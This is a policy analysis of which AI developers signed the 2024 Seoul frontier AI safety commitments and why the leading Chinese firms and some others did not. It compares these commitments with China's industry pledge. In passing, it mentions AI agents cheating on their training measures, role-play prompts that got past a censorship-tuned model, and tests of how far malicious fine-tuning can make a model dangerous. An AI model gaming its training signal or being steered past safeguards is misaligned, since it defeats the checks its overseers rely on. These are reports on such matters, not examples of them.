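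Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, seven companies published safety policies in response to a British paper on good practice. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven companies had made the White House commitments that July, except that Google DeepMind's parent, Google, made them in its place.

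On the summit's second day, a larger group of companies joined governments in a statement on testing the next generation of models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten names, or nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one, and all nine later signed at Seoul. The new names were Mistral and xAI. In the statement, the companies only "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing. The ministerial statement a week later was firmer, reporting that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

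The table compares the first sixteen signatories with these earlier lists and with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which companies announced a day after the Seoul commitments.

| Signatory | White House commitments | Safety policy for Bletchley | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
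| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | No | No | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | No | No | No | Yes |
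| G42 | No | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | No | No | No |

Eleven of the sixteen companies had already made promises to the White House, at the Bletchley summit, or both. They include every signatory from the United States, Canada and France. The other five, from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, had done neither.

The British press release supports part of this explanation. It describes the Seoul commitments as building on the Bletchley agreements "with expanded list of signatories", and mentions the White House commitments as another foundation. But that doesn't prove that officials used the old lists to decide whom to invite, and most of the eleven were prominent enough to be obvious choices anyway. The best evidence is the inclusion of Inflection, which had taken part in all three earlier exercises and which there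 was little other reason to include by May 2024.

### Countries and hosts

British officials were pleased with the geographical spread. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, welcomed "better representation across the globe". When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry's spokesperson stressed that the signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Emirates and China. These remarks show that the government valued the spread afterwards, while Singer describes an effort to recruit Chinese companies beforehand.

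If the organisers wanted a wide geographic spread, they applied the idea unevenly. Japan, India, Germany and Saudi Arabia all sent representatives to the Seoul summit, but no company from any of them signed, while two signatories came from Abu Dhabi. Geography also doesn't explain why the Chinese signatory was Zhipu rather than Tencent, which was at the summit.

Ties to the host countries probably helped Samsung and Naver get chosen. Samsung's inclusion is especially hard to explain by its models or its earlier promises. Its chairman addressed the summit by video and promised that Samsung would join international efforts to make AI safe and inclusive, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. But LG AI Research and SK Telecom, which are also Korean and were also at the summit, did not sign.

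Britain, the other host, had no company on the list. The British companies Arm (chip design), Conjecture (AI safety research), Darktrace (cybersecurity) and Faculty AI (AI consulting) had attended Bletchley, but none was a leading developer of general-purpose models. Britain may have had no suitable company to put forward.

### A second pledge in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments were announced, fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the AI Global Forum. The South Korean government ran this one-day event alongside the summit, and CSIS counts it as a separate conference with mostly the same participants.

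Eight of the fourteen had also agreed to the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. The World and Japan Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which reproduces the text, adds that Cisco joined in August.

The business pledge is broader and commits companies to less on severe risks. It covers AI in general and follows the summit's three themes of safety, innovation and inclusion. On safety, the companies promise to have internal policies for finding and managing risks, to respond to incidents, and to work on ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promise to help start-ups, train people, support developing countries and offer services useful to vulnerable groups. Offering internships would count towards the pledge. It has no risk thresholds, no promise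 to stop developing a dangerous model, and no deadline for publishing anything.

A telecoms operator such as KT could sign this pledge without claiming to be near the frontier of AI. The Korea Times quotes South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, describing it as a promise by "domestic and overseas tech companies" to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. Six of the fourteen companies that signed it were Korean, and none was Chinese, Emirati or French. By comparison, two of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Korean.

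The business pledge also names the Seoul commitments. Its signatories "recognize" them and promise to develop AI in line with them. Adobe, Salesforce and the four Korean companies therefore endorsed the commitments in general terms without taking on their specific duties.

The comparison suggests that the organisers aimed the Seoul commitments at a narrower group, the developers of large general-purpose models. Adobe and Salesforce fit this reading. Both had made the White House commitments and signed a less strict pledge in Seoul that week, so they evidently had no general objection to voluntary promises. The organisers may not have asked them to sign the Seoul commitments, or the companies may not have wanted to set thresholds and publish a framework.

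LG AI Research fits less well. It had its own family of language models, EXAONE, and at least as good a claim to be on the list as Samsung. No public record shows whether the organisers invited it to sign.

Eight Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not join the business pledge, although it was less demanding than the Seoul commitments. A company's absence from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that it objected to the pledge's terms.

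### The later four

The British government also did not explain why it chose Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia in February 2025. All four had already made some kind of safety promise. Nvidia had made the White House commitments, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Chinese industry commitments, and Magic had published its own policy.

But an earlier promise was not enough to put a company on the list. Singer counted sixteen companies that had signed the Chinese industry commitments but not the Seoul ones, and Britain added only two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI. It is not publicly known whether the four newcomers asked to join or the government approached them.

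## Why did most leading Chinese developers not sign?

Seven of China's leading AI developers have never signed the Seoul commitments: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot AI and Tencent. Their reasons have to be inferred. Singer offers the fullest explanations but quotes no company or Chinese official in support of them. Six of the seven signed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 (ByteDance through a subsidiary), so they can't all have objected to voluntary pledges in general. The Chinese commitments have much in common with the Seoul ones but lack the most demanding part, in which a company sets a limit on risk and promises to stop if it can't stay below it.

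### The seven companies

| Developer | Main business | Main model in May 2024 | Main models in 2026 | Signed the Chinese industry commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen1.5 | Later Qwen models | Yes |
| Baidu | Internet search | Ernie 4.0 | Later Ernie models | Yes |
| ByteDance | Video apps, including TikTok | Doubao | Doubao and Seed | Through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine |
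| DeepSeek | AI development | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek V4 | Yes |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones and chips | Pangu 3.0 | Later Pangu models | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | AI development | Kimi | Kimi K3 | No |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | Hunyuan | Later Hunyuan models | Yes |

In May 2024 several of these companies were fighting a price war. DeepSeek started it two weeks before the Seoul announcement with DeepSeek-V2, a downloadable model that was very cheap to run. On 21 May, the day the British and South Korean governments published the list of signatories, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

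At the time, none of the seven had a model that clearly matched the best American ones. On a strict reading of "frontier AI", the Seoul commitments would have required little of them, and their absence mattered mostly for models they might build later.

That changed quickly. By January 2025, Singer wrote, both Moonshot and DeepSeek had reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already described Tencent's Hunyuan as world class by some measures. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, had in some cases narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. According to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), the report's examples were DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Moonshot's Kimi. All four come from companies that did not sign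 at Seoul.

Other assessments went further. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) concluded that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even pulled ahead of their global counterparts, especially among open-weight models. *Red Lines* (June 2026), an American paper on national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). No Chinese model had led that ranking before. The leaderboard covers only one kind of programming, so it doesn't show that K3 was the best model overall. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, more cautiously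 describes K3 as looking almost as good as the best models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

K3 therefore probably qualifies as frontier AI under the Seoul definition, but its developer, Moonshot, has signed neither pledge. Because K3 is an open-weight model, Moonshot had to decide before release whether it was too dangerous, and it has not promised through either pledge to set a limit for that decision. Moonshot does some safety work. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, included an item in October 2026 on Kimi curbing cyber offence.

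The companies also differ in how openly they release their models. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that ByteDance releases only some of its models openly. According to the same article, Moonshot technicians said their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

### The Chinese government at Seoul

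The published outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) record that ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. China signed neither of these government agreements, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings on the second day but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers who joined promised to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, which are also the subject of the hardest part of the company pledge.

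The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) contradicts this, writing that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. But the opening sentence of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names all 27 countries, and China isn't among them. No Chinese company is on the Seoul AI Business Pledge either. The foundation also reports that no Chinese official attended the leaders' session, and that South Korea invited Chinese representatives to the ministerial session as a cautious attempt to engage China. Since China was not at the leaders' session, its absence from the Declaration reveals little about its views. Its absence from the ministerial statement is more informative, because Chinese officials attended that session.

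Some Chinese companies might well have stayed away because of their government's position. Singer notes that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities closely. But the government evidently did not prevent Zhipu from signing, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, when China still had not signed either Seoul agreement.

The Paris summit later that month is a further reason for doubt. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that China signed the final statement there, while the United States and Britain did not. Beijing was therefore willing to sign a text from the same series of summits, yet none of the seven absentees went on to sign the Seoul commitments.

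### Three other explanations

The organisers approached Chinese developers before the summit, which rules out lack of contact as the explanation for at least some companies. Singer takes this to mean that the absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". The approach doesn't really support that conclusion, since the companies may have declined because the pledge didn't interest them.

Singer explains the separate Chinese pledge by arguing that policy ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. China therefore tends to launch its own version of an international project before joining the original. In October 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, Chinese companies in 2024 had no domestic pledge to sign before the Seoul commitments.

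MiniMax and 01.AI fit the pattern. They signed the Chinese industry commitments on 24 December 2024 and were on the Seoul list about six weeks later. Zhipu doesn't, because it signed at Seoul first. In January 2025 Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join in Paris, which could make that summit a turning point, but only two did. The wish for commitments with Chinese roots may explain why the others waited, but it doesn't explain why they still haven't signed two years after the Chinese pledge.

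Singer also suggests that fixed limits on risk clash with China's economic policy. The government wants to use AI to boost growth and is trying to show that it won't repeat its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies, so such limits could look too restrictive. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which Singer co-wrote, describes frontier AI safety as secondary in China to AI development and economic growth.

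The Chinese industry commitments support this explanation, because their drafters kept much of the Seoul approach and left out the limits. Even so, it is hard to believe that Chinese institutions reject such limits altogether:

- In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning signs for risks such as biological weapons and self-replicating AI.
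- The founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions, calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic risks.
- CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance by the government think tank that drafted the Chinese commitments, recommends that companies define how much frontier risk they can accept. It gives OpenAI's framework as an example.

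All of this came after the Seoul summit, so opinion may have shifted. It also doesn't bind any company. A research institute recommending a limit is different from Alibaba or Tencent promising a foreign government that it will stop at one.

A simpler possibility is that the companies had little to gain. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found, from conversations around a conference in Shanghai, that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Being listed on a British web page doesn't help a company comply with any Chinese rule, while the domestic pledge at least had an industry ministry behind it. This explanation is also an inference, but it accounts for more of the pattern than the others do, including why companies that were willing to sign one voluntary pledge didn't sign the other.

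### The Chinese industry commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance launched its pledge on 24 December 2024. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises more weight than those of a purely private initiative. Working groups in the alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

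Seventeen companies signed:

- **Internet companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance's Volcano Engine
- **Newer developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI companies:** Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Telecoms companies:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and Huawei
- **Cybersecurity:** 360 Security Technology

Some of these developers are hard to recognise in the unofficial English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as Xiyu, its Chinese company name.

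Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges. Another 14 companies signed only the Chinese pledge and 17 organisations signed only the Seoul one, for a total of 34. ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine signed the Chinese pledge. Its signature is narrower than ByteDance's would have been, because it sells cloud services while other parts of the group develop the models and run the apps. ByteDance can reasonably be counted as taking part, but it is unclear from the text whether the pledge covers the whole group.

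Companies that sign the pledge make six commitments. They promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety and a specialist team, and to manage risks throughout development and use. They also promise to have experts attack their models to find faults before each release or update, and to protect training data from poisoning (deliberate tampering that makes a model behave badly) and users' data from leaks. The other commitments cover secure computer infrastructure, openness about what a model can and can't do, and research on risks in new areas such as AI agents and robots.

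CAICT followed up by giving the signatories a deadline of 15 March 2025 to send details of what they were doing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted to know about their safety teams and the data they used to test models, so it could compile good practices for the industry. It also referred the companies to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. The Seoul commitments had no comparable organiser asking companies for information by a set date.

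### Compared with the Seoul text

| Seoul undertaking | Nearest Chinese commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | I and II: manage risks throughout development and use; test models before release or update | The Chinese text has a firmer promise to test again at each update |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | I: define "realistic safety risk baselines" | The Chinese text doesn't define a baseline or require companies to explain it |
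| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | I: set out processes and measures for reducing risk | The Chinese measures have no threshold to meet |
| IV. Plan for reaching a threshold and, in the extreme, don't develop or deploy the model | None; IV includes emergency plans for infrastructure incidents | The Chinese text has no promise to stop |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to meet the commitments | VI: advance safety research | The Chinese promise is about research in general |
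| VI. Assign responsibility and resources within the company | I: name a leader and set up specialist teams | The Chinese text is more specific |
| VII. Report publicly, and share more with trusted actors, including the home government | V: disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | The Chinese text has no separate provision for sharing with government |
| VIII. Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | None; the introduction accepts oversight by "all stakeholders" | The Chinese text doesn't require an explanation |

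The main difference is in the second and fourth rows. A "baseline" in the Chinese pledge could mean a limit on acceptable risk or just a minimum standard of security, and the pledge sets no consequence for a model that fails to meet it. Concordia AI also concluded that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds. The Chinese pledge also has no equivalent of the Seoul preamble's promise to publish a safety framework by a deadline.

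In other respects the Chinese pledge covers more. It includes detailed promises on data and infrastructure, and it requires suitable safety measures when a company releases a model openly. The eight Seoul undertakings don't mention open release separately, although several of the strongest Chinese models reach users this way. The Chinese pledge also isn't limited to frontier AI, so Megvii, best known for facial recognition, could sign it whether or not its models were advanced enough to count as frontier.

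### The second round in Shanghai

CAICT and its partners presented a revised version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has seven commitments. The first five are essentially the same as before.

The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks in frontier fields and assessing how people could misuse AI in high-risk situations. The drafters removed the references to agents and robots. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the drafters did not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, sharing experience of managing risks, and wider access to AI skills. The revised text still has no thresholds for intolerable risk.

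Five more companies had joined the original 17 by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Qi An-Xin and Sangfor, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models, and Moonshot had still not joined. Of the 22 companies on the Chinese list, 19 had not signed the Seoul commitments.

AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, but there is only weak evidence that it withdrew. The association's members launched the revised text in their own names, and the version they published has no list of companies. According to Concordia AI, the alliance's website kept all 17 original signatories when it added the new five, so DeepSeek was still listed for the first pledge. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek did not publicly endorse the revision.

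The website also has short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the original commitments. CAICT reports that 18 companies contributed to this disclosure but doesn't name them. The summaries cover useful subjects, including team structures, risk baselines and methods for attacking models to find faults. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not very informative about individual companies. An outsider can therefore learn that the industry uses a certain practice, but can't check whether a particular company, such as Tencent, does.

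### Developments in 2026

CAICT's January 2026 report still gave the number of signatories as 22. Since then, the more visible activity has been in testing and regulation. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new set of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). These could provide better evidence than the summaries on the website if CAICT publishes results for each company.

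Concordia AI released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report on 14 July, and its briefings since then show that the official discussion has widened. In September they covered warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, and then a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework. In October they covered expert drafts of AI laws and DeepSeek's work to stop AI agents from cheating on the measures used to train them. These developments don't depend on the Seoul commitments, but they make it harder to treat a missing signature as a sign that a company or its government ignores severe risks.

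ByteDance also reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its model research unit (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). The department grew out of a data team, and the tasks TechNode lists are mostly finding, cleaning and checking training data. This work is relevant to the Chinese commitments, which emphasise data security, but much less relevant to the thresholds in the Seoul text.

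Chinese policy still favours releasing open models. The day after Moonshot released K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of K3, DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu's GLM 5.2. The government evidently has some idea of what would be acceptable, though it hasn't published a threshold.

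### Convergence, or different meanings of safety?

Singer read the Chinese industry commitments as a sign of "surprising consensus" between developers in China and the West. The commitments share an approach and sometimes identical language with the Seoul text, which suggests that the Chinese drafters borrowed from it. CAICT's use of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks in its follow-up is good evidence for the borrowing. If Chinese and Western companies made similar promises, they could build some common practice while their governments failed to agree.

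Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks this reading overlooks what "safety" means in Chinese regulation. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released standards that took effect that November. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In a set of sample questions linked to the standards, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power.

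Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that they probably understand the pledge the same way, with political security first. Both documents use the term "red-teaming", so a company could run political tests and say it had kept its promise.

Colville also tested the models by asking them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave only stock statements about the Chinese government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added praise for government projects.

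A Huawei project fits Colville's argument. In September 2025 the company presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model retrained to avoid politically sensitive discussion as well as toxic speech and helping with illegal acts. Business Today's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety, dodging politics* (2025) reports that the model blocked nearly all politically sensitive content in ordinary use, but only about 40 per cent when users disguised their requests, for example through role-play. DeepSeek was not directly involved in the project.

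Still, Colville's evidence is stronger on regulation than on the pledge. The internet regulator issued the standards, while a think tank under a different ministry organised the pledge, which doesn't mention socialist values. Its signatories agree to focus on how well large models reason and how reliably they work in fields such as medicine, finance and law. These goals have little to do with political censorship or with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

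CAICT has since moved somewhat closer to the concerns behind the Seoul commitments. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 version of CAICT's safety benchmark includes frontier risks alongside more familiar categories such as content.

Singer is therefore right that Chinese developers and institutions have adopted some of the same methods. But the claim of consensus goes too far, because testing a model and publishing information about its risks doesn't commit a company to any limit. CAICT's report describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and leaves out the thresholds.

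## Which major developers outside China never signed?

Almost every developer outside China that has trained a model close to the best signed the Seoul commitments. Saudi Aramco, an oil company that built its model for industrial use, is the only developer outside China on a mid-2025 list of the largest models that didn't sign. Better-known companies that didn't sign, such as Apple, Databricks and LG AI Research, were well behind the leaders in May 2024, and Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab didn't exist yet. None of these companies appears to have publicly refused to sign or explained why it didn't.

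### A test for absences

A missing signature matters most if the company has a general-purpose model near the frontier. The commitments include no measure of how near a model is, so one has to come from another source.

One such measure is the computing power used in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists the publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. That is about half its estimate for GPT-4, and European Union law uses the same threshold to identify models for stricter rules. As of June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed 33 such models from twelve developers, nine of them outside China. Eight of those nine signed the commitments (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), and Aramco did not.

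This test is stricter than the one the pledge's organisers applied. Eleven of the twenty signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, have no model on the list. But with a much lower threshold, almost every developer that didn't sign would count as a notable absentee. In an early count, Epoch AI found 81 models that met a threshold of 10²³ calculations, a hundredth of the one used here, and another 86 that might.

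The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI searched exhaustively only among seven developers known to have enough hardware, and looked for other developers' models mainly through benchmarks and leaderboards. When a developer kept its training details secret, Epoch AI often had to infer the computing power from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the method gave nearly twice the true figure and wrongly put the model above the threshold. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out, so the list may be missing a developer that never signed.

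Comparing developers by capability leads to much the same answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from several benchmarks into a single score. According to its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six developers had a model scoring above 50 in July 2026. Four were outside China (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI), and all four had signed.

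A cut-off of 50 is strict, since it excluded Google that month even though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored about 157 on a separate index from Epoch AI, close to the 158 or so of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top ten places in Epoch AI's *Models*, a ranking that includes releases up to September 2026. If "frontier AI" means only models that match the very best, every frontier developer outside China has signed.

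### Saudi Aramco

Aramco announced its model, Metabrain, in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. The company said the model had 250 billion parameters and was trained on seven trillion data points. A common rule of thumb for the number of training calculations is six times the parameters times the tokens. If each data point was one token, Metabrain took 1.05 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which it labels low-precision, and Aramco would drop off the list if the true figure were slightly lower.

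Aramco built Metabrain for jobs such as analysing drilling plans and choosing where to put wells. The public can't use it, so there are no independent test scores to compare with those of GPT-4 or Claude. It also may not be general-purpose as the commitments use the term. Aramco is technically an exception, but its absence is not a serious gap in the list of signatories.

### Developers that had models in May 2024

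Several better-known companies also did not sign. The table covers six that had built their own language models by the time of the Seoul summit. None of their models is on Epoch AI's list of the largest.

| Absentee | Headquarters | Language model in May 2024 | Took part in the Bletchley or Seoul summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Cupertino, US | OpenELM (small research models) | No |
| Databricks | San Francisco, US | DBRX | Bletchley |
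| Stability AI | London, UK | Stable LM 2 | Bletchley |
| AI21 Labs | Tel Aviv, Israel | Jamba | No |
| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg, Germany | Luminous | Bletchley |
| LG AI Research | Seoul, South Korea | EXAONE 2.0 | Seoul |

**Databricks** has the best claim of the six to a place on the first list. It sells software for storing and analysing data, and in March 2024 it released DBRX, briefly one of the strongest models that anyone could download. DBRX used 36 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of Epoch AI's threshold. It was still probably a better general-purpose model than anything IBM or Samsung had built, and both of them signed.

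**Apple** is the largest of the six companies, but it had barely entered the field when other companies made the Seoul commitments. Three weeks later, it announced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers. The features used a small model on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers, and could pass some requests to ChatGPT. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Google's Seoul commitments cover Gemini, but Apple has made no such commitments about what it builds on Gemini.

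Apple did make the White House commitments in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept them, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, against an average of 53. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, because the evidence stopped at the end of 2024, when most of the others had had over a year to act, and companies got no credit for work they hadn't disclosed. But the Seoul commitments also include disclosure, and on this evidence Apple would have had a lot to do to meet them.

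**Stability AI** is the most notable British company that never signed. It had made the White House commitments, but it specialised in images and its language models were small. Epoch AI reports that its image model Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10²³ calculations to train, under a hundredth of the threshold. The company was also short of money, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, had resigned as chief executive two months before the summit.

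**AI21 Labs** and **Aleph Alpha** sold language models to businesses, much as Cohere does. AI21's Jamba, released in March 2024, had 52 billion parameters and used 12 billion of them at a time. Aleph Alpha had been Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. By September 2024 it was moving away from competing with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was no longer enough for a business. Aleph Alpha later signed the EU's code of practice.

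**LG AI Research** is the only one of the six that attended the Seoul summit, so it almost certainly knew about the commitments. It joined the less demanding Seoul AI Business Pledge that week. The British government's page doesn't list the companies the government approached, so it is unknown whether anyone asked LG AI Research or the other five to sign the commitments.

The White House commitments that Apple and Stability AI made overlap with the Seoul ones on testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. But, like the business pledge, they don't require a company to set a limit on risk.

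A company could also publish a safety framework without signing the commitments. The twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 all came from signatories, but METR organises its index around the Seoul list and might miss frameworks from other developers. For example, the index omits the framework from Shanghai AI Lab, which never signed.

### Japan, India and Germany

Some countries that were funding national AI models had no company among the signatories, though their governments took part in the summit. Germany and Japan joined a statement on cooperation in AI safety science, as DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) reported, and India was one of the 27 countries behind the ministerial statement.

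Japan's industry ministry began a programme called GENIAC in February 2024 to help domestic developers pay for computing power. Eleven days before the Seoul announcement, a group including Fujitsu and the Tokyo Institute of Technology released Fugaku-LLM, which they had trained on Japan's best-known supercomputer. The model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10²² calculations, or about 1/700 of the number used to train GPT-4.

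On 7 February 2025, the day Britain added its four late signatories, the OECD launched a tool for developers to voluntarily report how they follow a G7 code of conduct on AI, as MLex noted. Japan's Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank were among the companies that had agreed to use it, but these four are not on the Seoul list. There is no record of whether Britain or South Korea approached them.

India's programme was at an earlier stage. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, in March 2024. In April 2025, two months after the last change to the British list, it chose a start-up called Sarvam AI to build a national language model. In May 2024, India had no developer whose absence from the list would have been surprising.

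In Germany, the publicly funded research project OpenGPT-X released a seven-billion-parameter model for the EU's official languages in November 2024. Aleph Alpha was the only German company that might have signed as a developer of large general-purpose models, and by then it was giving up on building them.

The weakness of these countries' models is a reasonable but incomplete explanation for their absence, since Samsung and two Emirati organizations signed despite also being far from the frontier.

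### Companies founded after the summit

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders on 19 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul commitments. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it still had no product.

Both of the tests above would miss a company like this, because outsiders can't score a model they can't use, and Epoch AI counts only models that developers have disclosed. The Seoul commitments could still be relevant to it, because some of their duties apply before a company releases anything. Safe Superintelligence could have joined in February 2025 with the four late signatories, but it is not publicly known whether it had a model to which the duties would have applied.

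Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, introduced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025, eleven days after Britain last updated the list. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and allowed developers to download and customise it (Ghaffary, 2026). It intended Inkling mainly as a base for customers to adapt, and described it as "not the strongest overall model available today", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. A smaller successor, Inkling 2 Mini, scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index that November. Thinking Machines is therefore a well-known non-signatory, but it has not so far been a frontier developer.

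Thinking Machines did carry out some of the work that the Seoul commitments describe. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own safety tests on Inkling, had four independent organisations test it, and then trained it further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond what already existed from models people could download.

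The Seoul commitments require developers to set thresholds in advance. This standard instead compares a new model with what is already available, so it becomes more permissive whenever another developer releases something more dangerous. Thinking Machines partly allowed for this by also considering whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

### South Korea's newer developers

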